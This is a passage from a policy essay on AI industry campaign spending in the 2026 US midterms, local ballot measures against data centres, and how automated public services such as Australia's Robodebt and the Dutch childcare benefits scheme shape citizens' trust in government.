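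Bores lost the June primary to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an opponent of regulation, though Leading the Future could claim to have punished a lawmaker for regulating AI. It is unclear how much the attack advertisements contributed to Bores's defeat, and NPR thought they had mainly made him better known.

Leading the Future also lost some of its own support because of the victory. Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Brockman, the company's president, cancelled a second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. During the race, one employee from OpenAI and one from Anthropic had become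 the main funders of a separate committee supporting Bores, which shows that a company's staff don't necessarily share the political interests of its president.

Another opponent, the Guardrails Alliance, appeared in the same month as the primary. It describes itself as a group of workers and activists, and was founded to counter industry committees such as Leading the Future. It had far less money than either network, but it did not depend on an AI company.

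### The autumn retreat and the results

Meta's American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million in July and August, and the company's California group refunded $3 million in August. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain further. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Sledge calculated in late October that the AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future instead said that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make an unknown candidate familiar and shape their views on AI. Both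 explanations fit the timing, but only the first accounts for the refunds and the cancelled donation.

The industry also changed how it campaigned. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, spent more than $5 million on television advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The advertisements named no candidate and presented data centres as a source of work for electricians and engineers. According to Truthdig, they ran while data centres were one of the main issues in Ohio's Senate race.

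| Network | Money received | Spending | Candidates for Congress elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $125.8 million by October 29 | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | $80 million for its nonprofit by September | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |
| Meta's four committees | $65 million, with $25 million later refunded | No comparable total | Mostly state races |

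Leading the Future's success rate may overstate its influence on elections, because a committee can build an excellent record by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. The committee may still earn goodwill, but not all the winners it supported agree with it. Byron Donalds received more than $2 million in supportive advertising on his way to becoming governor-elect of Florida, and then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

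Cryptocurrency and AI committees did much worse in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve that had a result by the next morning, and the side the committees supported had lost nine. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from cryptocurrency, including over $64 million in Ohio. The AI industry's largest loss was in South Carolina, where two committees tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

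Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where AI committees spent little or nothing, so a national swing towards the party could explain Graham's defeat even if AI played no part. The swing also hurt Public First, since several Republicans it supported lost. Its successes included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had written two of the most sweeping state AI laws and were elected to the House of Representatives.

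The industry can get much of what it wants without a majority. Most federal legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election. A lobby that only wants to prevent stricter rules can therefore succeed with 41 senators, whereas supporters of new rules need 60, a majority in the House and the president's signature. But Leading the Future needs a new law if it wants Congress to override the states.

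The companies can also lobby between elections. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to the campaign finance group Issue One.

### Towns against data centres

In the same election, communities in ten states voted on 41 local data centre measures, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

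Ohio had 20 of the data center measures. The cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted for outright bans, with 76 and 77 percent in favour, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Voters elsewhere often chose narrower measures, such as a 180-day pause or a limit on projects that draw more than 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

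Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Data Center Resistance, a group on the winning side, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, money did not decide these votes. Residents could get a question onto the ballot with signatures and volunteers, which made *C* small, and each had an obvious personal reason to turn out.

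Opponents could also build on earlier local organising. Mother Jones traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution fought pollution from a data centre run by Elon Musk's xAI. In Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80 percent voted for restrictions, Black and Latino residents had already spent years opposing pollution from warehouses and lorries.

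Events have only partly followed the order the theory predicts. At the national level, investors organised first, and the Guardrails Alliance appeared ten months after Leading the Future. Locally, residents were organising before the industry's committees had bought any advertisements. Data Center Watch, which follows these disputes, counted at least 48 projects worth more than $156 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. Fierce opposition also halted a large Meta data centre in the Netherlands in 2022. Concentrated winners have an advantage where organising is expensive, as in a congressional election, but a much smaller one at a town council meeting.

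State governments have slowed construction too. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, a few months before its senators moved against the sales tax exemption.

### Complaints about buildings and complaints about AI

A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of what a voter thinks about AI. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones that people at the door almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. The ballot measures mostly concerned electricity demand, size, land, water and the public's right to be heard. None of the voter concerns that the National Law Review lists is about what the computers do.

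| Complaint | Would it remain if the building did no AI work? | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Yes | Operators pay for the power plants and lines they need |
| Water use | Yes | A limit on water, or another way of cooling |
| Noise, pollution and lost farmland | Yes | Different sites and cleaner generators |
| No say in the decision | Yes | Public hearings or local votes |
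| Jobs lost to automation | No | Help for workers, or limits on automation |
| Harm from AI systems | No | Safety rules, or limits on delegation |

A developer could answer the first four complaints without making any concessions on AI. The National Law Review, whose readers are mostly lawyers and businesses, suggests that projects with their own power supply may win approval more easily. If enough companies do this, many residents could drop out of the opposition, leaving those who worry about jobs or safety to continue without them.

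Polls show both kinds of concern but seldom separate them well. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. An August survey for the news site Heatmap put opposition to local data centres at 75 percent. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, which is a judgement about the technology. In the same poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result cannot show which mattered. People may also call an issue crucial when they would have voted the same way without it.

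Politicians have good reason to keep the two together, because a candidate can point to a building that raises people's bills more easily than to an algorithm. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the progressives in the House, interpreted the results as a mandate to protect jobs and freedom from "AI billionaires". This is the second of Jacobs and Weaver's mechanisms, in which ambitious politicians turn a local loss into a national issue. If such politicians later regulate AI itself, the towns' anger over electricity will have affected decisions about delegation that the towns never voted on.

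The new limits also create winners. Many existing sites keep their legal rights, and a data centre that already has permission and a power supply faces fewer new competitors and can charge higher rent. Its owners could defend the limits their industry fought.

### Did policy create the lobby?

Adoption policies could have created the AI industry's lobby only if they came first. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, dates the industry's heavy spending from late 2024, when companies and executives gave millions to Trump's inauguration. Federal agencies got their first $1 chatbots in August 2025, the month Leading the Future launched, so its founders cannot have been responding to habits civil servants formed by using them.

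The amounts also suggest that the lobby would exist without government customers. Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A $200 million defence contract is small by comparison, and the investors who financed Leading the Future had far more to gain from the market as a whole than from government contracts.

Anthropic's case is a further, rough test. If government contracts had been its main reason for political spending, one might have expected it to spend less after the federal ban of February 2026. But its donations to Public First Action rose from the $20 million it had announced that month to about $40 million by September. The ban could also have given Anthropic a new reason to want allies in Congress, so its donations don't rule out an effect of government policy.

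In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Callander (2025) explains how markets produce lobbies by describing a race between policymakers and a new industry. Nobody knows the right rules for a new technology at the start, because many of its harms appear only when people use it widely. Wider use also enlarges the industry, giving it more money, workers and allies. By the time a policymaker knows which rule she wants, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

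In a simplified example with invented numbers, regulators learn enough to write good rules once the industry's sales reach $200 billion, but the industry can block rules once its sales reach $150 billion. The industry wins whether it grows quickly or slowly, because slower growth delays both the learning and the lobbying. Regulators can win only if they learn enough before sales reach $150 billion, for example by making companies report accidents, or if the industry needs more than $200 billion in sales before it can block rules.

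Some learning, such as from court rulings or long-term studies, takes years however large the industry is. If regulators need five years, slower growth helps them, and a government that subsidises adoption makes it harder for its own regulators to keep up. But Callander also cites work by the economist Joshua Gans on when it is worth speeding up an industry so that society finds out about the harms earlier.

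Callander also lists what turns market power into political power:

- **Numbers:** how many votes the industry, its suppliers and its customers can deliver.
- **Message:** how much sympathy the public has for it.
- **Money:** what it can spend.
- **Coverage:** whether its supporters live in the places that decide elections.

In November 2026 the AI industry had plenty of money but a poor message. It had few workers in most districts, and a data centre employs few people once construction ends. Callander, following Olson, advises anyone predicting a political outcome to look at interest groups more than at polls. He makes an exception for voters who care enough about an issue to let it decide their vote, and many opponents of data centres were probably such voters. The elections therefore fit his account of power better than they fit the rule that the larger industry wins.

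### What policy added

Regulation clearly affected when and where the industry fought. Leading the Future spent more against the sponsor of the RAISE Act than against anyone else, and Meta set up its state committee as state AI bills multiplied. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the committees that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz funded aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. This is policy feedback, but it came from laws that restrict AI and had little to do with government purchases and subsidies. It closely resembles the backlash Patashnik describes.

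Google hired its first Washington lobbyist only after it went public, according to the Los Angeles Times, so growth alone doesn't always bring an industry into politics early. AI companies moved sooner partly because they feared regulation and had the example of the cryptocurrency industry. Cryptocurrency firms had shown in 2024 that a large fund could frighten candidates of both parties, and their network, Fairshake, spent another $166 million in 2026. They built it with almost no government customers, which is good evidence that wealth and a regulatory threat can produce a powerful lobby without any adoption policy.

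Some organisations owe their purpose to a government policy that favours AI. Innovation Council Action announced that it would spend more than $100 million on the elections, according to Fox News. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, championed the group, which built a scorecard that ranks lawmakers by how closely they follow Trump's AI agenda, including faster data centre construction and a single set of federal rules. The group's founder described its job as making sure that Trump "doesn't fight that battle alone". Officials who promote a policy and then encourage a group to defend it are acting much as Pension Bureau officials did after the Civil War. However, the group's announced budget is only an intention, and it would have found wealthy donors even without the agenda.

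Nvidia may be another example. Its lobbying budget rose to $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 level, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Over the same period, the federal government supported data centre construction and reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. A company has an obvious reason to lobby a government that decides which countries it may sell to. But Nvidia also became the world's most valuable company, and that market success gave it more to protect and more money to spend on lobbying.

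Where the money was spent is less informative. Scripps News found clusters of races linked to Leading the Future in Georgia, New York and Texas, where developers are building many data centres. A tax exemption might have created local interest groups that the network could work with. But these are also large states with many seats, and New York's share includes the campaign against Bores.

### A divided industry

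Callander hoped politicians could keep control by dividing the industry. One way is to keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most sympathetic public image, so that no single firm has everything a strong lobby needs. Rival companies would then lobby against each other and reveal what they know about the technology. He also suggested that a legislature set up a dedicated AI agency early, or give one existing agency clear authority, before companies learn to look for the friendliest regulator.

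By 2026 the industry had split without government involvement. OpenAI wanted only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supported state laws like those in New York and California. White thinks the political fight mirrors the companies' commercial rivalry. The split weakens any claim that AI companies form a single constituency, at least on regulation. Public First's $15 million gave Bores more support than a lawmaker in his position could have raised from small donors.

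The rivalry has produced less public information than Callander hoped. Voters in Manhattan heard about the RAISE Act, but most voters elsewhere saw advertisements about Trump or drug prices. Lobbyists may be more forthcoming in private, where Congress could use one company's testimony to check another's.

Callander also warns that politics can lock in a technology. The first companies in a market are usually the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own products. Newcomers then have a reason to copy the established approach, because companies that do something different are easier to exclude. When a product is locked in through repeated use, people at least get better at using it, but Callander sees no such benefit when politics causes the lock-in. His prediction remains untested, because the election spending so far has mostly concerned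 who should regulate AI and how strictly, not which kinds of AI system the law should favour.

Both networks are enthusiastic about AI. They disagree about safety reporting and state laws, but neither campaigns to have fewer decisions handed to AI, and rival suppliers still share an interest in further delegation. Opposition to handing over more decisions comes mainly from unions and civil liberties groups, along with newcomers such as the Guardrails Alliance, which spent a little over $1 million campaigning against two candidates.

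Adoption policy could still strengthen the lobby in ways that money did not in 2026. A subsidy can put AI into bakeries and warehouses in every district, which would give the industry customers in more places and, if the tools worked well, more sympathetic people to speak for it. Build American AI has already tried presenting electricians as the face of the industry, and its next advertisements could feature the owners of small firms.

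## How automated public services change what citizens think of government

Nearly everyone has to deal with a public office, whether to file a tax return, claim a benefit or get a permit, and people draw conclusions from how it goes. Pierson's interpretive effects begin with these encounters. As AI systems handle more of them, people may change their minds about whether government works and whether it responds to them. Those opinions could then affect how they react when an agency wants to delegate more to AI.

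### What people learn from a public service

Most of the evidence comes from services with human staff. The American welfare recipients whom Soss studied judged the whole government by the caseworkers who controlled their benefits. In Sweden, Staffan Kumlin found that people who used universal services, which treated them as customers, trusted politicians more than users of means-tested services did. Some of that gap probably exists because people who need means-tested help may have other reasons to be dissatisfied.

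An applicant learns from a caseworker how well the office works and whether anyone there will listen. Automation can make the office seem more efficient but less willing to listen. A woman who gets an answer in two days instead of six weeks has reason to think that government has improved. But if the form has no space to explain that her working hours changed in March, she may also conclude that nobody is listening.

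People can feel relieved when they no longer have to deal with a caseworker. Jennifer Sykes and her colleagues found that the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages in the United States, gave recipients a feeling of social inclusion, partly because they claimed it through the same tax system as everyone else instead of a welfare office. Some early childhood programmes in the United States and Denmark gave disadvantaged parents a part in decisions, and those parents gained skills and confidence. An automated service could avoid stigma fairly easily, as the tax credit does, but giving parents a say takes staff time.

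### Benefits that people do not recognise

Mettler uses the term "submerged state" for American government benefits that reach people through the tax code or private organisations, so that they may not notice the government's role. A homeowner who deducts mortgage interest, for example, pays less tax but never receives a cheque. Mettler's *Why Americans Can't See Government* puts the cost of such benefits in the tax code at $1.1 trillion a year, more than Social Security cost at the time.

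Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, analysed a survey that first asked Americans whether they had ever used a government social programme. Fifty-seven percent said no. Interviewers later asked about 21 specific programmes, and 96 percent of this group turned out to have used at least one. The table gives Mettler's figures for some of these programmes, as reproduced in Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) and LBO News' *What?* (2011).

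| Programme | Users who said they had never used a government social programme |
|---|---|
| Tax-free education savings accounts | 64.3% |
| Mortgage interest deduction | 60.0% |
| Student loans | 53.3% |
| Social Security | 44% |
| Unemployment benefits | 43% |
| Medicare | 40% |
| Food stamps | 25% |

Some of these people may have known that the money came from the government. In American politics, "government social program" can suggest help for the undeserving poor, and a retired person may see a pension as something earned. But Mettler and Koch found that people who had used a larger number of direct programmes were more likely to say they had used a government social program, while using hidden programmes did not have that effect. So the design of a programme seems to matter as well as the wording of the question.

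People who can't see a policy can't reward or punish anyone for it. Mettler's example is the Obama administration, which extended benefits to the middle class in 2009 and 2010 mostly through hidden programmes, so most Americans did not notice them. The benefits still had defenders, because the industries and wealthy households that gained most knew what they were getting. If public AI systems are equally hard to see, the discussion about them will be mostly among suppliers and agencies.

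### What automation hides

Homeowners notice the saving from a tax break but overlook the government's role in it. With automation, people usually overlook the AI system instead. When a system refuses someone a benefit, that person sees the government's name on the letter and doesn't notice the system's role. The table extends Mettler's reasoning to four uses of automation, and the entries in its last column are inferences.

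| What the agency automates | What a citizen notices | Who probably gets the credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a benefit without an application | Money in the bank | Perhaps nobody |
| Scoring applications behind the scenes | A decision letter | The agency, or the caseworker who signed it |
| Answering questions with a chatbot | The chatbot, and perhaps its maker's name | The agency, the company or both |
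| Checking old claims for errors | Nothing, until a demand for money arrives | The agency, and ministers only if someone traces the rule to them |

Paying benefits automatically would help people who never claim what they are owed, but it might also leave fewer people aware that they have a benefit to defend. A column on Mettler and Koch's research, reposted on Snuffysmith's Blog (2012), reported that people most readily recognised programmes for which they had to apply at an office. They were somewhat less likely to recognise Medicare, where eligibility is mostly automatic.

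Few people know enough to object to hidden systems. *Automation scenarios* (2024), a study of public attitudes in three European countries, cites research showing that only a minority of citizens know that public bodies make automated decisions. Parviainen, Koski and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, warn that administrators can avoid responsibility for a decision by blaming a complex algorithm, a design flaw or missing data. They also suggest that people who face procedures they cannot understand may compensate by trusting the authorities too much. Such trust could keep a bad system in use for years.

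A hidden system earns little gratitude when it works well, and the public may first learn of it when a serious failure attracts journalists and lawyers. How soon this happens depends on how easily the people harmed can compare their experiences. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to help set grades for exams that had been cancelled because of the pandemic. Students across England received their results on the same day and could compare them with what their teachers had predicted. The government abandoned the grades within days. Errors in a benefits system can take longer to come to light if they affect people one at a time, because those people have no shared occasion to compare their cases.

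### Reading about AI in government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to being told about the automation. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain, recruited through an online panel to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions of how the state might handle tax, welfare applications and risk assessment in bail decisions. After each one, they answered questions about their trust in government, their sense of losing control over its decisions, and whether the state should use more or less AI.

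The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of each description. One described human officials doing the work, and another described an AI system doing it faster and more cheaply. The other three repeated the benefits of AI and added a paragraph about a risk. In the dependency version, the state had lost the staff who could do the work without AI. In the contestability version, people could hardly get a human to review a wrong decision. In the assessability version, nobody could tell how the system reached its decisions.

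| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control (1 to 7) | Views on more AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 | 45.4% wanted more |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | About 4.50 | 23% wanted more |
| AI with benefits and dependency | Below 3.21 | 5.43 | Most wanted less |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | Below 3.21 | 5.36 | Most wanted less |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | Below 3.21 | 5.43 | Most wanted less |

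Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but also made people feel less in control, by 0.25 standard deviations. Reading about the risks reduced their sense of control much more, by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, and lowered trust below its level under human officials. Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call the likely result "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency lead to wider use, which makes people aware of what they have lost.

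The rise in trust may be partly due to the questions asked. One of the two questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a description of a faster service was likely to raise the score. The comparison also favoured AI, since the human officials were slow and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI in the second version had no faults.

The paragraphs on risk were equally one-sided. In one, tax officials were "at the mercy of the AI system", and in another the tax service had become a dehumanised bureaucracy. These passages read more like newspaper reports of a scandal than a notice an agency might send with a form. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people would respond to a vivid account of failure, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a calm explanation of the same risks. The paper also reports the same figure, 45.4 percent, for people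 who wanted more AI and for people who already felt a lack of control, which may be a coincidence or an error.

The dependency version closely resembles the hypothetical office that cut its caseworkers from 1,000 to 300. People strongly dislike such a loss when they hear about it, but an agency has little reason to tell them. It can advertise its faster decisions without mentioning the staff cuts.

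### Experience and information

People may learn less from experiencing automated decisions than from reading about them. In February 2023, researchers invited 2,375 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to take a survey and then do a further task. Some workers learned that an algorithm had decided which task they would get, and others that a member of the human resources team had. Those who got the task they wanted earned $3, and the rest earned $1 for what was secretly the same work.

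Workers read eight comments by experts and rated their tone. For some workers, seven of the eight comments were favourable to AI, for others seven were critical, and the remaining workers read about fashion. Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer sent them another survey, which asked whether algorithms should replace people in decisions such as sending police patrols, granting parole and allocating food stamps. The second survey received 1,502 responses.

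Having an algorithm as a boss did not measurably change anyone's views on these questions, including those about parole and food stamps, whether or not it had given them the better task. But workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they had evidently noticed it. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally".

The comments changed people's views, and the effect lasted until the later survey. Workers who read favourable comments became more supportive of algorithms in public decisions, even if they had been sceptical at first. They were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion readers to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while workers who read critical comments were 8 points less likely. On the combined scale the shift was small, about 0.04 points for favourable comments. The comments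 barely affected views on parole and restraining orders, which most people wanted humans to decide.

This seems to conflict with Soss's research, in which people generalised readily from their own treatment. But a welfare recipient depends on one office for months or years, and a caseworker obviously represents the state. A worker who misses out on $2 from an online employer learns something about that employer. People may connect a personal experience with government only if it is important enough or a journalist or politician makes the connection for them. In early 2023 neither American party had a clear position on AI in government, and Democrats and Republicans among the workers gave similar answers. Once the parties take sides, new information may have less effect.

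The experiment suggests that automating a service will not by itself turn people for or against more automation. What they hear about automation could matter more, which would give an advantage to those who can pay to reach them, including the industry groups that advertised in 2026.

### Simple tasks and complex ones

People also distinguish between kinds of work. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) compared attitudes in Britain and Japan, using online surveys of 987 British and 2,157 Japanese respondents from November 2024. Respondents rated their support for AI from 1 to 5, once for simple routine tasks in public administration and once for complex tasks.

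| Average support (1 to 5) | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2.72 | 2.23 |
| Japan | 3.08 | 2.75 |

Pickering and colleagues describe both publics as relatively open to AI in routine work, but support seems cooler than that, because only the Japanese score for simple tasks is above the middle of the scale. People who thought AI was beneficial supported it much more, and so did people who trusted the government, although the link with trust weakened once the researchers accounted for opinions of AI.

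Given that link, a scandal in one agency that lowers trust in government as a whole may also lower support for AI in agencies that have done nothing wrong. Pickering and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results cannot show whether trust causes support.

The survey let people decide for themselves what "complex" meant. *Automation scenarios* instead described particular systems to 4,501 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden in autumn 2021. On a scale from 1 to 4, a system that sorted unemployed people into groups for training scored between 2.27 and 2.47. One that estimated the risk of harm to a child in its family scored between 2.79 and 2.90, although that decision seems more delicate. People may have thought that protecting a child justified a tool they would dislike at the job centre. The child-protection scenario also ended in a home visit by social workers, so the process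 still involved human staff. An agency therefore cannot predict reactions from a task's complexity alone.

### Robodebt

In July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The system did not use modern AI. It usually calculated debts by "income averaging", which meant spreading a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and comparing the result with what the person had reported while claiming. If the figures differed, the person had to prove that they did not owe money.

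In an invented example, a student claims a benefit for 26 weeks while earning nothing. She then gets a job, stops claiming and earns $26,000 over the other 26 weeks. She reports all her income correctly. Averaging spreads that income across the year at $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid $425 in each of those 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,525 that she doesn't owe.

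Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who reported to the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes steady earnings throughout the year. This is a poor assumption for the many benefit claimants who are students or don't work standard full-time hours.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or about A$4,000 each. In 2022 the government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, under Catherine Holmes. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted Holmes's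 conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and made many people feel like criminals. Recipients learned that the state suspected them, which is much harsher than learning that a machine had made a mistake.

The demands carried the department's name, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The criticism had little effect for years. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government kept the scheme. It won the May 2019 election with Robodebt still running. That November, as a Federal Court case exposed the weakness of its legal position, it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. According to The Conversation, the eventual remedy came from community activism, investigative journalism, political scrutiny and legal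 aid. All of these depended on people outside the department putting individual cases together.

Holmes's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and received 1,092 submissions, according to Information Age. Her report found that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It also calls the projected savings unreal and lists the costs of running the scheme, trying to fix it, settling a class action and cancelling the debts. Governments that book savings from automation before they have a working plan run the same risk of finding that the savings are unreal.

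Holmes made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated government services and a body to monitor and audit them. In November 2023 the government accepted nearly all of them, at least in principle, and a year later it opened a consultation on the framework. It also announced 3,000 more staff for Services Australia, which had replaced the old department, mainly to shorten waiting times. Robodebt's effect on trust is unknown because nobody had surveyed its targets before their letters arrived. The scheme undermined itself in that it ended in refunds and gave welfare advocates a powerful example to use against later proposals. But Holmes recommended better rules for automation, and the government kept using it.

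### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to working parents in advance and can reclaim it later. It used a model to score each application for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. The model treated lack of Dutch nationality as one sign of risk, a practice that the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

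The software selected parents for investigation, but people and the law caused much of the harm. Officials read the rules as all or nothing, so a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost parents the whole year's benefit. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros and lost homes, jobs or marriages as a result. The highest administrative court accepted this strict reading until October 2019. Human review did not protect the parents because officials were suspicious from the start and had little freedom or inclination to be lenient.

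Hundreds of the victims had used the same childcare agency, which gave them a way to find one another that most Robodebt victims lacked. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up their cases. In 2017 the national ombudsman concluded that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published what the authority had tried to keep secret.

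A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats, and he stayed in office. The report was probably right to blame all three branches of government, but this made it harder for voters to punish anyone in particular.

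The effects on law and staffing lasted longer. Parliament had already allowed officials to depart from the benefit rules in cases of hardship. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and set up a new organisation to assess their files, which needed many caseworkers. It also launched a public register of government algorithms in 2022. Omtzigt founded a party that campaigned for better government and won 20 of the 150 seats in parliament in 2023, but lost them all two years later. Dutch trust in politics fell after 2020, but the pandemic and other disputes happened at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall the scandal caused.

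The scandal did not turn Dutch governments against automation in general. The state had to hire people to repair the harm, and it now plans to use AI to help cut its civil service. Parviainen and colleagues cite a count of more than 60 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had cancelled or paused. Individual systems often erode their own support, but governments go on buying others.

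### Wanting less and getting used to it

Public opinion can limit automation even without a scandal. Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in 1995. When government does more of something, people ask for less of it, just as a thermostat turns the heating down in a warm room. The thermostatic effect can occur without anyone changing their idea of the right temperature. If *P*\* is the amount of AI that people want and *P* is the amount the government uses, the demand for more, *R*, is

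*R* = *P*\* − *P*

Suppose people want the government's use of AI to be at 60 on an invented scale, and it is at 40. They want 20 more. If the government moves to 55, they want only 5 more, although they like AI as much as before. If it goes past 60, they want less.

Habituation works the other way. People come to accept a practice once it is normal, so their preferred level rises with use. Suppose it rises by *h* for every point that use increases. Then

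change in *R* = (*h* − 1) × change in *P*

| Invented example: use rises from 40 to 55 | Preferred level afterwards | Demand for more, previously 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No habituation (*h* = 0) | 60 | 5 |
| Partial habituation (*h* = 0.5) | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| Full habituation (*h* = 1) | 75 | 20 |

If people only partly get used to AI in public services, they slow its spread but let it go further than they would once have accepted. If they get fully used to it, public opinion sets no limit, because each expansion shifts their preferences by the same amount. This change in attitudes might come mostly from new claimants, since someone who first applies for a benefit in 2035 may never have known an office where a person made the decision.

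One result of the British experiment looks thermostatic. Among people who read about human officials, 45.4 percent wanted more AI, compared with 23 percent of those who read about a beneficial AI system, perhaps because the second group thought the state already had enough. Most people who read about risks wanted less AI than the state had in the description, which suggests that their preferred level had fallen too. But the experiment compared different people who read about imaginary services for a few minutes, so it could not detect habituation.

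The other evidence doesn't settle which effect is stronger either. Working for an algorithm did not make the American workers more accepting of algorithms in government, though one short job is hardly long enough to form a habit. In *Automation scenarios*, Germany had less experience of digital government than Estonia and Sweden, yet Germans were the most positive about the job-centre system and the least positive about the child welfare system. The differences were small. Polls on data centres are no better guide, because they often don't separate opinions of the buildings from opinions of the technology.

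To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to question the same people before and after an agency automates a service, and ideally compare them with people whose service stayed the same. They would need to record who knew about the change and whether the decision went in each person's favor, since an applicant who gets the money quickly may not care how the decision was made. They would also have to question people again several years later, because a thermostatic reaction could appear within months, while habituation may take so long that the agency has already lost the staff it would need to return to human decisions.

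## Safeguards that create their own defenders

Public opinion may turn against an automated service too late to help, so a safeguard depends on people who will resist when a minister or company tries to weaken it. Most safeguards start with very few such defenders.

A law that makes AI developers pay for independent audits puts the costs on a few firms and spreads the benefits thinly over millions of people, the reverse of a subsidy. If an audit prevents an accident, the public won't hear about it. Political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that such laws usually need an energetic advocate or a scandal to pass. Once a law passes, the public loses interest, but the developers still have to pay for audits.

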